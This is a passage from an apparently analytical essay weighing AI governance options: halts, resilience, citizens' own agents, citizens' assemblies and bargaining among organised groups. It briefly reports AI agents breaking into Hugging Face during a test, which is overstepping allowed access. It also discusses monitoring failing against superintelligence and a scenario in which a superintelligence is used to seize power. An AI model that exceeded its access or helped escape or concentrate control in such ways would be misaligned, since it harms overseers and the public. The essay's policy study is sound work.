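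A breakthrough in cheaper methods of building AI would be a serious problem for Scher and colleagues too. They propose restricting research into such methods, which is the kind of escalation that Kapoor and Narayanan predict. The objection about concentrating power applies less to a halt than to licences and export controls, which leave the strongest AI with a few companies or countries. A halt would stop those few from building anything stronger.

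### What resilience could not withstand

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group of forecasters, answered the 2025 essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They expect AI to enter a cycle of improving itself within two to ten years and to become far more capable than any system the essay considers. They argue that cautious hospitals and courts would not slow this down, because the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. They accept that monitoring and other controls will help while AI is close to human level, but they compare relying on such controls after that to using a good password against Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service.

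They also deny that disagreement about a risk's probability is a reason to ignore it. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent, and two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one that differed tenfold. Yet few people conclude that governments should ignore nuclear war. This answers anyone who would do nothing about AI until the estimates improve. It doesn't show that a worldwide halt is the right response, since a government can prepare for a nuclear war without taking control of every other country's reactors.

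Events have supported each side on different points. AI's effects on jobs have been gradual, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had trusted them with an important job, so testing AI on minor tasks is not always safe. In November 2025, both groups said in a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, that they expected AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By late 2026, AI systems were proving major mathematical theorems. This makes a policy that depends on slow progress riskier, though it doesn't show that superintelligence is close.

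According to the same statement, both camps agree that human-level AI built within a decade would not be a normal technology, that nobody has solved alignment, and that rapidly improving AI in secret would be dangerous. They also agree that current AI must not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or government decision-making. Both want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and public reports on safety. These measures would create little new power beyond the authority to demand information, and they would help citizens contest what companies do. But they would not stop a company that reported a dangerous project and then continued with it.

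### Lazar's trade-off and agents that serve citizens

In *Navigating the AGI Reckoning* (2026), Lazar warns against dismissing the possibility that AGI will kill everyone. But he thinks that efforts to reduce the risks of AI encourage people to centralise authority, and that these efforts might succeed "at the expense of acutely undermining core liberal democratic values". He therefore asks how to advance safely without concentrating too much power, and whether people ought to build AGI at all, a question he also raised with Pascal in 2023.

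Part of his answer is to change whom AI agents work for. If the big platforms own the agents that people use for everything online, the platforms will be able to watch and steer most of what people do. He and Cuéllar would instead give citizens agents of their own. An agent could filter the news according to its user's considered interests, warn her about manipulation, or defend her computer against attack. It could also advocate for her, for example if a rich opponent tried to silence her with lawsuits. Community groups could use agents to consult thousands of members and press their case with officials.

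Each citizen would authorise her own agent and could dismiss it, so this arrangement does well on consent. But changing agents would be easy only if several companies offered good ones, and Lazar and Cuéllar doubt that such a market would last without deliberate support. They also argue that people should not hand collective decisions to agents, because those who lose need a procedure simple enough for them to see how they lost. A citizen's agent would therefore help her take part in politics, whereas coherent extrapolated volition would act on a forecast of what she wanted.

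Michael Dickens is much more pessimistic in a 2026 essay. He argues that liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no single bad actor can do too much damage, and that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would by default end that balance, whether a dictatorship or a democracy built it. He imagines that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first one and the head of the project decides to seize power. The superintelligence could defeat the army if the president sent it to capture the data centres, and DARPA could refuse an order from Congress to give up the system. Elections and courts would continue only if whoever controlled the superintelligence allowed them to.

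Dickens sees two possible solutions. AI might progress slowly and spread widely, so that nobody gets far ahead. But the best systems need supercomputers, their developers want to keep them to themselves, and wider access would make misuse easier. Alternatively, a superintelligence might refuse any order that violated people's liberties. A law could require developers to train it this way in public, while the developers were still too weak to ignore the law. Even then, a small group would control the training, and a system that protected liberal democracy forever might prevent people from replacing it with something better.

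Readers objected that several superintelligences might hold one another in check, and that officials would take over a project like DARPA's before it could win. One reader pointed out that Robert Oppenheimer did not use the atomic bomb to seize power. But Oppenheimer would have needed aircrews and soldiers to obey him, while the controller of a superintelligence might not need anyone's obedience. A balance between superintelligences would protect their owners from one another, but it wouldn't necessarily give anyone else a say.

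Lazar and Cuéllar's proposals don't answer Dickens, because the proposals concern agents with roughly human abilities that still need some supervision. Such an agent could help a citizen win a case against a company that obeys the courts, but it could do little against someone strong enough to ignore them. If Dickens is right, there is a democratic argument for a halt even if alignment turns out to be easy, since a halt is the only one of these arrangements designed to prevent anyone from having the power to ignore the courts.

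### Who decides whether to train the next model

Companies could also share decision-making with the public. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) measure how far companies have done this with a scale called the Democracy Levels, modelled on the levels of automation in self-driving cars. They mostly have in mind citizens' assemblies, in which a representative group, usually picked by lot, hears evidence, deliberates and decides. The table applies their levels to a company deciding whether to train a more powerful model.

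| Level | What the public process does | The decision to train |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company decides alone |
| 1 | Informs the decision | The company asks an assembly for advice and may ignore it |
| 2 | Specifies the decision | The assembly's decision takes effect unless the company vetoes or amends it under rules set beforehand |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The assembly decides whether training goes ahead, and the company can't veto the result |
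| 4 | Starts automatically | Any plan to use more than a set amount of computing power triggers a binding assembly |
| 5 | Governs the whole system | Public bodies with checks on one another also decide what triggers an assembly and how it works |

Ovadya and colleagues think the case for sharing a decision is strongest when it affects outsiders, they can't reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to make sharing it worthwhile. The decision to train a potential superintelligence meets all three conditions. Yet companies have mostly reached only level 1 on the group's scale. The group places Anthropic's 2023 experiment with public principles there because the company decided how to use the results. Meta's Oversight Board reaches level 4 when it rules on individual posts, but it was never designed to represent the public.

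A high level is therefore not enough. Ovadya and colleagues also ask whether participants are representative and well informed, whether anyone can manipulate the process, whether the company can legally bind itself, and whether the public accepts the result. The size of the panel also matters. Suppose 55 percent of the public would favour training after hearing the evidence. A random panel of 101 people would still vote against it about 16 percent of the time. With 1,001 people, fewer than one panel in 1,000 would do so.

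An assembly might also approve a model that kills everyone. One precaution would be to let the assembly forbid training but never order it, so that a company's safety staff could still refuse to train a model the assembly had approved. Emergencies are harder to handle. Ovadya and colleagues count them as a reason to choose a lower level, though a level 4 process could prepare for predictable ones.

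The biggest problem is that an assembly binds only the company that agreed to it. If the assembly rejects a model, a rival at level 0 can train it instead. Governments could put every company in their territory under the same assembly, since the framework also covers regulators. To bind companies abroad, they would need a treaty with inspections and penalties. Public participation can make a halt better authorised, but someone still needs the power to enforce it.

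### Parties, unions and other lasting publics

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han think the debate about AI and democracy relies far too much on assemblies picked by lot. In their view, democracy is a continuing contest between groups with different interests. Parties, unions, churches and social movements teach people to bargain with opponents they will meet again. Losers accept defeat because they expect another chance to win. An assembly that meets for a few weekends and then disbands creates no such relationships.

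In a companion post, *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, Farrell argues that an assembly picked by lot can show what people might think because it resembles the public. But members of the public didn't choose the people in it to act for them, and those people don't report back to anyone. The assembly may also have disbanded by the time outsiders want to complain. Farrell notes that OpenAI invited proposals for democratic processes in 2023, but the results were not going to be binding. The company suggested questions such as when its AI should criticise public figures, and left out who decides whether to release a new model and who gets the money.

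Farrell and Han give the example of an American algorithm for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but patients and donors' families gained a place in it. The participants disagreed about what was fair, and the process took a decade to reach a compromise that most could accept. AI companies are often only months ahead of one another, so a process this slow could influence a permanent regime for AI but not the next training run.

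Organised groups also represent some people much better than others. AI companies can pay for lobbyists, while the billions of people who might lose their lives or jobs are mostly unorganised. In a dictatorship, independent unions and parties may be illegal. If the government didn't control who took part, a lottery would at least give a farmer there the same chance of a seat as a banker. Level 5 could partly meet Farrell and Han's objection, because it allows permanent bodies that check one another. Unions and patients' groups could have the right to put questions to an assembly, challenge its evidence and campaign to change its rules.

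### What each arrangement gives up

None of these arrangements keeps safety, speed and self-government intact.

| Arrangement | Safety | Speed | Self-government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced halt | A secret project or a cheaper method could defeat it | Negotiation may take years, and useful AI arrives later | Most people have no vote over the states that enforce it |
| Resilience and open models | Defences may fail against a superintelligence | AI keeps advancing while society builds its defences | Developers can expose people to risks they never accepted |
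| Citizens' own agents | They can't restrain whoever controls a superintelligence | People need time to build agents they can trust | People may come to depend on the companies behind the agents |
| Binding assemblies | Rivals elsewhere can ignore them, and members can make mistakes | Each decision takes weeks or months | A few hundred people decide, and nobody can vote them out |
| Bargaining among lasting groups | A compromise may be too weak to prevent a disaster | Agreement can take a decade | Well-organised groups outweigh everyone else |

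Slow procedures do the least harm when the question is whether to end a halt. Inspectors would already be preventing dangerous projects, so assemblies in many countries could spend a year studying the evidence, parties and unions could campaign, and legislatures could then vote. This would also help define the "strong public buy-in" that the Statement on Superintelligence requires but leaves undefined. There is much less time for this when deciding whether to start a halt, because companies will keep training new models while people deliberate.
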